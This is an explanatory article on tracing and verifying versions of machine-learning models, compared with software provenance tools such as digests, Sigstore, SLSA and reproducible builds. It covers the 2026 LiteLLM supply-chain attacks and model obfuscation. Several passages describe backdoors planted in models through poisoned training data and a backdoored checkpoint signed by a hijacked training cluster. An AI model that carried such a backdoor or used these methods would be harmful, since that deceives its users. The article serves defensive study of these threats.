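# Tracing and verifying versions of machine-learning models, compared with software provenance

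## How software versions are traced and verified

Developers distribute a trained machine-learning model as a set of files containing its weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the configuration and code needed to run it. They often release new versions, other people publish modified versions, and copies spread across hosting sites, company servers and personal disks. Someone with a copy may need to know which version it is, whether anyone has altered it, and what it was made from.

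Software engineers faced this problem first, and their solutions fall into two loosely separated categories. Provenance is the record of who produced an artifact, from which inputs and by which process. Supply-chain security is the protection of every step between an author's source code and a user's machine. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that these mechanisms do not transfer to AI systems. Judging that claim requires some familiarity with what each mechanism does for ordinary software and where it fails even there.

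### Four questions about a release

Source code is text that people write and review. A build turns it into the artifact that users install, such as a compiled program, a package archive or a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run). Most users never look at the source, so a good deal can go wrong in between without their noticing. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Are these the released bytes? A digest, a short value computed from the file, answers this.
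2. Who released them? A digital signature answers this, within limits.
3. What did the producer make them from? The usual evidence is a provenance attestation, a signed, machine-readable statement of the inputs and the process.
4. Does the claimed process yield them? A reproducible build lets other people repeat the process and compare the results.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A file can match its published digest even though an attacker published both. A company can validly sign a file that it built from the wrong source. Provenance that lists the right source is still only a claim until someone repeats the build to check it.

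### Digests, commits and lockfiles

A cryptographic hash function H takes a file x of any length and returns a short value H(x), called the digest. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Flipping one bit of x changes about half the bits of H(x). No known method of finding a second file with the same digest as a given file is better than trying files at random, which would take about 2^256 attempts. Finding any two files with the same digest would take about 2^128 attempts, which is also infeasible. Users can therefore check whether two files of many gigabytes are identical by comparing 64 characters. They need to get the digest from a source the attacker cannot modify, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can also replace a digest posted there.

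Version control relies on the same property. Git, the system most projects use, identifies each commit (a recorded state of the project) by a digest of all the files, the author and message, and the identifiers of the commits before it. A commit identifier therefore fixes the whole history behind it, though many repositories still use the older SHA-1 function, for which researchers have produced collisions. A tag such as "v2.4.0" gives a weaker guarantee, because it is a label that people with write access can move to a different commit. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the main public registry of Python packages, therefore advises maintainers to refer to commits by their digests.

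Lockfiles extend the idea to dependencies, which are other people's packages that a program relies on. A lockfile lists each dependency with its exact version and digest, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. `pip freeze` records only packages and their versions, so it does not produce a lockfile in this sense, as PyPI points out. The missing digests matter because a version on PyPI can consist of several files, often one for each operating system. Until July 2026, anyone with a project's publishing credentials could add a new file to a release that was years old. PyPI now rejects new files once a release is more than 14 days old, according to an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. PyPI knew of no case of anyone abusing the gap.

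### Signatures, keys and public logs

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The producer keeps the private key and uses it to sign the digest of the release, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. That could be someone other than the producer if the producer didn't guard the key well. The user must also have the right public key. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to models from many AI providers, keeps its public key in its own repository. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) recommends fetching that key by commit hash rather than by release tag, because someone could move the tag.

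Producers have to store private signing keys for years, and sometimes lose or leak them. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers "keyless" signing, which still uses keys but discards the private key within minutes. The signer logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives an identity token, a short signed statement that the holder controls a certain account. An automated build can also get a token, which identifies the workflow (the script of build steps) and its repository. The signer's software generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the identity. The software then signs the artifact's digest, submits the signature and certificate to a public log, Rekor, and discards the private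 key. Sigstore's documentation covers signing container images, ordinary files, Git commits and attestations.

Someone verifying the artifact later checks that the signature matches both the file and the public key in the certificate, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the log entry dates from within those ten minutes, and that the identity is the one they expected. The identity check matters because anyone with a supported account can get a valid Sigstore certificate and use it to produce a valid signature.

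Rekor is a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter one unnoticed. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, depends on every entry. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies the neighbouring digests along the path to the root, which takes about log₂ n digests for n entries, or about thirty for a billion. A similarly short proof shows that a later version of the log only adds entries to an earlier one. A producer who watches the log can therefore find signatures in its own name that it never made, and an attacker cannot erase them unnoticed, although the log does not prevent bad signatures from being made.

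### One release, from commit to installation

Ana maintains tidebook, an invented Python library that computes tide tables. She writes a fix, a colleague reviews it, and the merge produces commit 7c1e… in the repository harbour-tools/tidebook. Ana tags the commit v2.4.0, which starts the release workflow on a hosted build platform. The platform boots a clean machine, fetches the commit, installs the compiler and libraries listed in the lockfile, and runs the build. This produces one file, tidebook-2.4.0.whl, whose digest is 9f3a…. The platform then writes a provenance attestation, signs it through Sigstore, and sends the file and the attestation to the registry. A few days later, a user's installer downloads both.

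The attestation's general format comes from in-toto, a framework at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. An envelope carries the signature and contains a statement, which links a subject (one or more artifacts, with their digests) to a predicate (the claim about them). The predicate here follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation that defines what build provenance must contain.

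| Field | Value for tidebook 2.4.0 | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| envelope signature | the build platform's signature | the signing identity that the verifier trusts |
| `_type` | in-toto Statement, version 1 | the formats that its software can read |
| `subject` | tidebook-2.4.0.whl, digest 9f3a… | the digest of the downloaded file |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | the kind of claim that its policy requires |
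| `buildDefinition`: `buildType` | hosted release workflow | the build types it accepts for this package |
| `buildDefinition`: `externalParameters` | harbour-tools/tidebook, tag v2.4.0 | the official repository and the expected tag |
| `buildDefinition`: `internalParameters` | the platform's own settings, such as the machine type | usually nothing; useful for debugging |
| `buildDefinition`: `resolvedDependencies` | commit 7c1e…, the compiler, the libraries | the reviewed commit; lists of bad packages |
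| `runDetails`: `builder` | the platform's identifier | its list of trusted build platforms |
| `runDetails`: `metadata` | run number, start and end times | the platform's logs, in an investigation |

The version number in `predicateType` can mislead readers because it stays at 1 even under SLSA 1.2, as VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains. VirtusLab also warns against mistaking the schema for evidence. A script could fill every field with plausible values, so the values are only as trustworthy as the platform that supplied them.

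Each comparison rules out a different failure. If the download's digest differs from the one in `subject`, somebody changed the file after the build, or the attestation belongs to another file. A wrong signing identity or builder suggests that the build happened somewhere else, perhaps on a laptop. If the identity and builder are right but `externalParameters` are wrong, the trusted platform built the wrong code. Even if the tag name is right, the tag could have been moved to a different commit, so the verifier also looks for commit 7c1e… among the dependencies.

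These checks work only if the verifier knows what to expect. For tidebook, someone must have recorded beforehand that releases come only from the harbour-tools/tidebook repository. SLSA leaves each software ecosystem or organization to define how consumers get these expectations and what happens when a comparison fails. That is understandable for a general specification, but it means much of the practical security depends on decisions the specification doesn't cover.

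Producers may also ship a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists an artifact's components in fine detail so that the artifact's owner can look up known vulnerabilities and licence terms. Provenance instead describes the build from the outside, in less detail. Under SLSA, the list of resolved dependencies is complete only on a best-effort basis, and its entries need not give a version or a licence. The SLSA specification compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on a food packet, and SLSA to the hygiene rules and seals that make the label believable.

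### What each SLSA level adds

Some attestations are much harder to fake than others, and SLSA's levels grade this difference. Version 1.2 has two tracks, one for builds and one for source code. On the Build track, Level 0 means the producer promises nothing.

Build Level 1 requires provenance, which the build platform generates automatically. This provenance may be incomplete and unsigned and, according to SLSA, is trivial to forge. It still helps catch honest mistakes, such as releasing software from a commit that never reached the official repository.

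At Build Level 2, the build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance. Verification then detects changes made to the file after the build. The standard example of an attack this would catch is the one on Codecov, a maker of code-testing tools. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where customers downloaded the product, and provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build.

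Build Level 3 addresses tampering during the build. For example, in the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, attackers implanted code on the build platform that added malicious behaviour to each build. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent runs from influencing one another and to keep the secret used to sign provenance out of reach of the build steps that the project writes. Someone who controls a build script can still produce a bad artifact, but cannot sign false provenance for it. SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases.

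The Source track, new in version 1.2, covers how a source revision was created. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a preserved history and provenance for each revision. Level 3 adds continuously enforced technical controls, such as a rule that nobody can push to the release branch until the tests pass. Level 4 adds review by two people.

A package at the top level of both SLSA tracks can still be bad software. SLSA does not assess code quality, and it offers little protection against a deliberately malicious producer. A rating also excludes an artifact's dependencies, so a program at Build Level 3 can depend on libraries at Level 0. Dependencies are excluded because otherwise no program could reach a level until its whole chain of dependencies had.

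The design concentrates trust in the build platform and in whoever can give it instructions. An engineer examines the platform once, and software then automatically checks thousands of artifacts from it. This takes much less work than deciding whether to trust each of thousands of developers with upload rights.

### Rebuilding the artifact

A reproducible build removes some of that dependence. It gives identical bytes whenever someone builds the same source in the specified environment. Ordinary builds don't, because the compiler writes the current time or the name of the directory it ran in into its output, or processes files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers have to track down such causes one at a time.

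Debian, a Linux-based operating system maintained by volunteers, has gone further with reproducible builds than most projects. In the continuous tests run by Reproducible Builds, 33,222 packages (96.9%) of Debian's "bookworm" release for ordinary 64-bit PCs (amd64) built reproducibly. Another 697 (2.0%) built but gave differing results, and 256 (0.7%) did not build. For the later "trixie" release, Reproducible Builds lists 36,427 packages as reproducible, again 96.9%. Debian records the environment of each build in a small control file so that the package can be rebuilt, according to the Debian Wiki.

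These percentages are slightly less reassuring than they look, because the tests build a package twice and compare the results. This shows that the package can build reproducibly, but users want to know whether the file on Debian's servers is what its source yields. Checking that requires rebuilding the distributed files themselves. Debian runs a separate service that does this, for which van Baal-Ilić reports a figure of over 95% for trixie on amd64, along with a tool that looks up the status of the packages on one's own machine. According to the Debian Wiki, however, it is still a stretch to call Debian as a whole reproducible.

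SLSA calls a build "verified reproducible" only if two or more independent platforms have corroborated it, and does not require this at any level. Independence is hard to achieve. If every rebuilder runs the same pipeline software, one flaw in it compromises them all. Closed-source producers would have to show their code to outsiders or pay for several separate build systems. Rebuilding also does not protect against malicious source code, because the rebuilt software contains the same malicious code.

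A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers another way to support a claim about a process. The hardware isolates a computation, even from the machine's administrator, and signs a statement of which program ran. The verifier relies on the chip's maker and design instead of repeating the computation. This is useful when repeating it is expensive or, as with training most large models, would not produce identical bytes.

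### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM had malicious versions published under its name twice in 2026, and the two attacks got past different checks.

According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the March attack on LiteLLM began when the project's release pipeline ran an unpinned copy of Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised, in an environment that also held the project's publishing credentials as static secrets. On 24 March the attackers put versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, and early evidence indicated that they uploaded them directly, bypassing the pipeline. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the newest. PyPI reports that the exposure lasted 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while the project reports about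 40 minutes.

Provenance is the natural defence against an upload of this kind, since the official workflow did not produce the files. But LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers only afterwards. Under that scheme, PyPI accepts short-lived tokens from a named workflow instead of a stored password, and can publish attestations that show users when a release did not come through the usual route. In March, LiteLLM's releases had no attestations, so a missing one could not alert users. Without them, LiteLLM audited its older releases by computing each file's digest, scanning for traces of the malware, and checking the contents against the corresponding Git commit.

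The project then rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases ran through a private repository and Trusted Publishers, the pipeline signed container images, and only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish. On 21 October, that pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), drawing on the project's root-cause analysis, reports that someone committed a file with a master key to a public repository in May. The team flagged the key, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to reach an internal system and extract an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and from there obtained the tokens of two engineers. Early reports traced the tokens to log files, but LiteLLM has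 since marked parts of its first statements as inaccurate or incomplete and points to the analysis of 23 October. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection and change the release workflow so that it took its source from a repository named Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm.

A digest check passed because users received exactly the file the project had published. A lockfile from before 21 October protected its owner by keeping the installation at an older version. But a lockfile regenerated during the nearly two hours that the malicious package was on PyPI would have recorded that package's digest.

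LiteLLM confirmed in its own account that the signature check on the container images also passed. Dholakia and Jaff had planned signing as a defence against stolen registry credentials, altered registry files and moved tags. The October attacker needed none of those because they had taken over the signing process. Human approval failed similarly. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, and the attacker held two engineers' tokens.

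Checking provenance could have stopped this attack. The container image's build records gave the look-alike repository as the source, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Software that compared that entry with the official name, character by character, would have rejected the image, although a person skimming the record might well have missed a hyphen. SLSA lists this type of attack among those that provenance exposes, and gives an older example in which a publisher shipped a browser extension that did not come from its supposed source. Still, the check would have worked partly by luck, because an attacker with owner-level access could perhaps have put the malicious code into the real repository, and the provenance would then have shown the expected source.

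A rebuild could also have caught the malware. The official source tag for 1.107.0 does not contain it, so a build from that tag would have differed from the published package. The build did not need to be reproducible byte for byte. The attacker had left the application code alone and added three files to the package, two of which Python processes automatically whenever it starts, as TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) describes. Comparing a list of the package's contents with the tagged source, much like the project's own audit in March, would have revealed the added files.

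Users who could do neither could wait before installing new releases. After March, PyPI had recommended that installers ignore any package less than, say, three days old. Several security firms spotted the October release within six minutes, and it was off PyPI in under two hours, after about 49,000 downloads. A three-day delay would have avoided it. Waiting protects users only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes exceptions for them.

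LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, moved to keyless signing, which leaves no stored signing key to steal. Keyless signing probably would not have changed the outcome in October, because a certificate issued to the project's own hijacked workflow would have carried the project's identity. But it would have left an entry in a public log, which might have helped the investigators because the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the workflow records.

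## Why the same checks fail on trained and obfuscated models

After the March attack, LiteLLM could audit its older releases by comparing their contents with the source code in Git. Someone with a suspicious model has no check that simple, because a weight file is a list of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody wrote or reviewed a text that specifies what they should be.

Digests and signatures still work, because they treat a weight file like any other file. The hard parts are working out what went into an intact file and judging how much a changed digest matters.

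These checks fail mostly because trained weights are opaque, meaning that reading them does not reveal what they do or where they came from. Obfuscation is a deliberate change to a model's names, structure, format or weights that hides information while keeping the model's function. It makes the checks less reliable, but the main problems would remain without it.

### No readable source

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the files of an AI system into symbolic and trained artifacts. Training scripts, container images and prompt templates are symbolic, and a reader can work out from their contents what they do. Checkpoints and everything derived from them are trained artifacts, whose behaviour depends on numbers that an optimization procedure adjusted until the model did well on its data.

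Compiled programs are also hard to read, but they have source code that somebody can review, and rebuilding the program lets them check that the file came from that code. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training code together with its training data. An engineer can read all of the training code and still learn little about what the model will do, because so much depends on the data. There is usually far too much data for anyone to read, and producers often keep it secret for commercial or legal reasons.

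Testing can miss a backdoor, which lets an attacker control a model through specially chosen inputs. Gu and colleagues, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus, trained a model with such a backdoor that still passed standard validation. Carlini and Terzis later planted one by contaminating 0.01% of a training corpus. Comparing versions is also less useful than it is for software, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can change nearly every weight slightly, and no single change means anything on its own.

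Cesarano and Monperrus sort the consequences into four gaps, each named after a property that AI systems lack:

- Verifiability: anyone can establish independently that an artifact is what its producer claims.
- Versioning: an operator can pin a working assembly of components and return to it later.
- Observability: an operator can detect a change in a running system's behaviour and attribute it to the component that changed.
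- Traceability: anyone can list and verify all of an artifact's ancestors and descendants.

The versioning gap arises because components depend on each other in ways that no package manager records. For example, an adapter (a small set of extra weights) works only with the exact base model it was trained on. A search index works only with the embedding model that turned its text into vectors. If an operator updates the embedding model and keeps the old index, every file still passes its digest check and the system still runs, but the search results get worse. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole assembly that also records the dependencies between its components.

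To illustrate the observability problem, Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system whose answers get worse after two weeks in which its operators re-indexed the documents, tightened a content filter and edited the prompt. The dashboards show normal speed and error rates, so the team can't easily tell which change was responsible. They contrast this with traditional software, which they say fails loudly. That contrast seems overdrawn, since plenty of ordinary bugs produce wrong answers without any error message. Still, a programmer can read a suspect change to a program, which nobody can do with a change to a checkpoint.

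### A second training run gives different weights

The verifiability gap comes mostly from arithmetic. Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In symbols, with ⊕ for addition followed by rounding, (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c need not equal a ⊕ (b ⊕ c). Real machines keep more digits, but the same effect occurs in later digits.

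Training consists largely of enormous sums, and several things can change the order of the additions. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a GPU may split a sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial results in a hardware-specific pattern, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Scheduling can change the order even on a single GPU, because some operations add partial results in whatever order they finish. The training framework may also choose between several algorithms for the same layer. Fixing the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the order of the additions. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so tiny differences compound over millions of steps.

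An outside rebuilder needs identical bits on different hardware, which the deterministic modes in many frameworks don't guarantee. PyTorch's mode substitutes deterministic operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Intel's oneMKL, a mathematics library, has a similar option whose guarantee holds only while the program, the processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. A training run can therefore repeat perfectly on the producer's machines and still give different results on somebody else's.

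If repeated training runs don't produce identical weights, a rebuild loses its value as evidence. Suppose an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a checkpoint with a backdoor, and the cluster signs its usual attestation. A customer who can afford to repeat the training on clean machines gets different weights. An honest run would also have given different weights, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus, who give a version of this example, conclude that SLSA and in-toto only relocate the problem, because the verifier now has to trust whoever signed the attestation. They also point out that a lost training record, unlike a build log, cannot be regenerated by running the process again.

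Some training can be reproduced, however, so they go too far in calling training "inherently non-reproducible". DeepSeek-V4's training stack is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. *OPEN-1B* comes with software that can audit any step of its model's pretraining, using NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors.

*CertiSum* (2026) goes further. For training in MXFP4, a four-bit number format, it keeps training states identical bit for bit across AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and across different ways of dividing the work among them. Products of such short numbers can often be added in a 32-bit running total without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the sum. In the example above, a machine with four digits would have got 1,008 either way. CertiSum certifies when no rounding occurs and switches to slower exact methods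 otherwise. *CertiSum* reports that training this way is often still faster than training in the common 16-bit format BF16.

Producers can therefore make a training run repeatable bit for bit if they plan for it. Checkpoints from ordinary training runs, which presumably include most of those now in circulation, cannot be checked this way. Even when a run is perfectly repeatable, an outsider needs the data, the complete configuration and enough hardware to repeat it.

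### Different weights, same function

Two files of ordinary software can also differ in every byte and do the same thing. A very small network is enough to show exactly how this happens in neural networks.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of the hidden units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. The incoming weights are W1 = [[1, 2], [3, −1]], with one row for each unit, and the outgoing weights are [2, 1]. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units compute 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

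Someone could swap the two units, moving each outgoing weight with its unit. They could then double the incoming weights of the unit that now comes first and halve its outgoing weight.

| Version | First unit, incoming | Second unit, incoming | Outgoing weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| After the swap | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 8 | 4 |
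| After the rescaling | (6, −2) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 8 | 4 |

The outputs agree for every other input as well. Write w_j for the incoming weights of unit j and a_j for its outgoing weight, so that the output for an input x is

f(x) = Σ_j a_j · ReLU(w_j · x).

The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so the swap doesn't change the output. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). Multiplying w_j by α therefore multiplies the unit's value by α, and dividing a_j by α cancels that exactly. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out both arguments for layers of any width, with a bias term (a constant added before ReLU) that must move or scale with the incoming weights. All three versions in the table have different digests, and all six weights differ between the first and last versions when compared position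 by position.

A layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000! possible orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, and each unit can also have its own scale factor. Reordering works with any activation function, but as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, rescaling needs the property used above and fails for functions without it, such as sigmoid and tanh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys the wider family of these transformations.

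The equalities hold in exact arithmetic. On a real machine, reordering a wide layer changes the order of its sums, which can alter the last digits of the output. A verifier who compares outputs therefore has to allow a small tolerance.

Conversely, identical weights can behave differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how a language model's outputs can vary with the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many requests the machine processes together). This happens even when the prompt and software are the same and the model always picks the most probable next word. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites accuracy differences of up to nine percentage points for one model with 7 billion parameters. If two people's copies have matching digests, they have the same model but may get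 different answers from it.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the ambiguity caused by weight symmetries by comparing the functions that networks compute. This loses some information about origin, since two models might behave alike because one is a copy of the other or because both were trained on similar data.

### Models with several parents

The traceability gap concerns lineage, the graph of an artifact's ancestors and descendants. Merging combines the weights of two or more checkpoints, for instance by averaging them, so the result has at least two parents. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher, so the student depends on both the teacher and the dataset used to train it. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that software derivations have a single parent, and that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent the lineage of models because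 they "model single-parent, deterministic transformations".

The specifications don't support this. In the earlier example, the provenance of the invented library tidebook listed a commit, a compiler and several libraries as inputs to one build. In SLSA provenance, `resolvedDependencies` is an array of any number of inputs, and `subject` can hold several outputs. The link format in in-toto's *Metadata Model* records all the files that went into a step and all the files that came out, with their digests. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes linked attestations as a hypergraph, which is a graph where a single edge can join any number of nodes.

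The provenance formats also do not require a deterministic process. SLSA defines provenance as a description of how a platform produced an artifact, and treats rebuilding by others as optional.

A weaker version of the claim is true. The formats can record a model's history, but producers lack a common vocabulary for it. Suppose a tool merges checkpoints A and B, giving A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. Its provenance can list the digests of both, but `resolvedDependencies` is an unordered collection, so the positions in the list cannot show which parent received 0.6. The tool can record the weights in `externalParameters`, which may hold any structured data, but its author would have to invent the field names, and other people's verification software would not recognize them. The same problem arises in marking one input as a teacher and another as a dataset, or in recording that a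 checkpoint shipped because it met a safety threshold, which Cesarano and Monperrus also want in the graph. Producers also lack an agreement on what each organization in the chain should attest, as Cesarano and Monperrus argue too.

SLSA's tolerance of incomplete lists also matters more for models than for software. Omitting a minor library from a software build's record usually matters little, but a model's record without one of its training datasets could be missing the model's most important ancestor.

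Cesarano and Monperrus use LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with accompanying text, to illustrate the problem of missing lineage. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 1,008 items of child sexual abuse material. The Observatory recommended that developers deprecate models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. Nobody could produce a list of those models, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

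### What obfuscation adds

An unobfuscated model file usually lists the names and shapes of its layers. It also contains the weights, which an investigator can compare with those of known models. Obfuscation can remove these clues to the model's origin.

People obfuscate models for legitimate reasons. Many phone apps contain a model so that the user's data need not leave the phone, and anyone can unpack the app and take the model. An attacker can then copy it, or study its weights to craft inputs that fool it. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, adapted the idea of code obfuscation to this problem. Their tool works on models in the TensorFlow Lite format, which is common on phones, and generates a modified version of the software library that runs them. It applies five operations:

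1. Renaming replaces the name of each layer's type, such as "Conv2D", with a random string. Layers of the same type get different names.
2. Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the model file and into the code of the modified library.
3. Neural structure obfuscation gives false shapes for the layers' outputs. It either makes them up at random or pads them all to the size of the largest.
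4. Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers.
5. Extra layer injection adds layers that do not affect the result.

The modified library ignores specific layers and connections, so the model still computes the same function. Zhou and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 random inputs each and found no difference in the outputs. The models ran about 1% slower and used about 20% more memory.

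Researchers also measured how far shortcuts and extra layers hide a model's structure, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. After they added 30 of each to a fruit-recognition model, it scored only 0.48 against the original. The original scored 0.99 against a skin-cancer model, so structure was poor evidence of identity even before obfuscation.

Encapsulation moves a model's weights out of the model file and into the compiled library, so a manifest for such a model has to include the library. The obfuscated model files shrank to a few kilobytes, while the library grew by between 8.7 and 126.1 megabytes. If somebody recorded or signed only the model file, an attacker could replace the weights in the library without changing that file's digest.

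### How well such protection holds

A year later, largely the same team showed that the protection was weak. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) observed obfuscated models while they ran. The software needs the correct weights to compute the correct answer, so those weights must appear in memory at some point. On the same ten models, *DynaMO* recovered 98.76% of the weights on average and told genuine layers from injected ones with 99.89% accuracy. Each model took between 5 and 20 minutes.

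Their remedy, DynaMO, keeps the true weights out of memory. It multiplies one layer's weights by a factor and compensates in a later layer, much like the rescaling in the small network above. An observer then sees weights that are used in the computation but differ from the originals.

*MirageNet* (2026), a later scheme, varies this approach by shuffling the channels within each layer and adding decoys. It also produces separate recovery metadata that includes the permutations and random seeds. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, lists ModelObfuscator and DynaMO among the defences against reverse engineering and notes that they make app files larger.

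Attackers seem to have kept up with obfuscation, at least in published tests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, treats this limit as inherent to obfuscation, since the obfuscated parts must still combine into the original function whenever an authorized user runs the model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tested an attack on several methods of obfuscating language-model weights. On average, its attack performance was 1.45 times that of an attacker who can only query the model, and full access to the weights would have given 1.46 times.

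These results are a problem for companies that rely on obfuscation to protect a model, but they only partly help someone trying to establish a model's origin. Zhou and colleagues counted a weight as recovered if it was correct to within 0.0001, which is close enough to compare with a known model but not to reproduce its digest. Other attacks aim to recover a model's abilities, and they can succeed without revealing which checkpoint the model came from. A permuted file also contains no record of its units' original order, so an investigator needs a candidate for the original model and a way to match the units in the two files.

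### Seven changes and four checks

The table gives the result of each check on files derived from an original checkpoint in seven different ways, assuming the checker also has the original and its producer's signature. "File comparison" means comparing the two files' weights number by number. "Rebuild" means repeating the change from the same inputs and comparing digests.

| Change | Digest | Original signature | File comparison | Rebuild |
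|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | matches | valid | identical | matches |
| Re-serialization (same weights, different file format) | differs | fails | identical values, once software has read both formats | normally matches with the same converter |
| Quantization | differs | fails | close values, after conversion back to a common precision | can match with the same tool, settings and any sample data |
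| Permutation of hidden units | differs | fails | large differences, though the function is the same | matches if somebody recorded the permutation |
| Fine-tuning | differs | fails | often small differences in many weights | usually differs |
| Merging | differs | fails | partial resemblance to each parent | can match with the same parents, proportions and software |
| Encapsulation | differs | fails | no weights left in the model file | matches only with the recorded random choices and a reproducible library build |

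Every version except the exact copy gives the same result in the digest and signature columns. Someone who sees only a failed digest check can't tell a harmless change of format from a fine-tune that planted a backdoor. File comparison separates some of these cases, but it makes the permuted model look much less like the original than a fine-tuned model does, even though the permuted model computes exactly the same function as the original and the fine-tuned model's behaviour has changed.

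Rebuilding works better here than it does for training, because most of these changes involve no training. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose dividing a model's history into segments. Verifiers would repeat the deterministic steps, such as preprocessing, serialization and quantization, and compare digests. They would rely on attestations only for the training. This seems sensible, but it works only if someone has kept the inputs and settings of every step.

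### Signing an obfuscated model

A producer who obfuscates a model can still let users verify it, most simply by signing the obfuscated files. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match the subjects of an attestation purely by digest, whatever the files contain. One attestation can cover both the stripped model file and the library that holds its weights, and users can check both without learning anything about the original.

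The producer can also record the link to the original in an attestation that lists the obfuscated files as its subjects and the original checkpoint's digest as an input. A plain signature isn't enough because, as SLSA explains, the signer and the verifier would have to agree separately on what it means. If the original is confidential, the producer can keep the attestation private and show it to an auditor or a court when necessary.

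A producer can also commit to the link in public without revealing it. Let d be the digest of the original. The producer picks a long random number r, computes c = H(r ‖ d), where ‖ means joining the two values end to end, and publishes c in the attestation for the obfuscated files. To prove the link later, the producer reveals r and d, and anyone can recompute c. The producer cannot substitute a different original afterwards, because that would require another pair of values with the same digest. Without r, outsiders could search for the original by hashing the digest of every public checkpoint and comparing each result with c. An entry in a transparency log would show when the producer made the commitment.

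All of this establishes only what the producer claimed, which may be false. An auditor who has the original model and the obfuscator's recorded random choices can repeat the obfuscation and compare digests if the library build is reproducible. If it isn't, the auditor can run both models on many inputs and compare the outputs, but this is weaker evidence. Recovery metadata like MirageNet's could be part of such a record if the producer keeps it.

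Obfuscation therefore defeats attempts to infer a model's origin from the file, but it doesn't interfere with signing, which is enough when the producer is cooperative. However, a company could take somebody else's open-weight model, permute its units, and sign the result together with provenance that names one of the company's own training runs. The signature would be valid and every digest would match. To show that the provenance was false, an investigator would need evidence from the model itself, such as a fingerprint that survives permutation.

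## Signing a complete model version and verifying it

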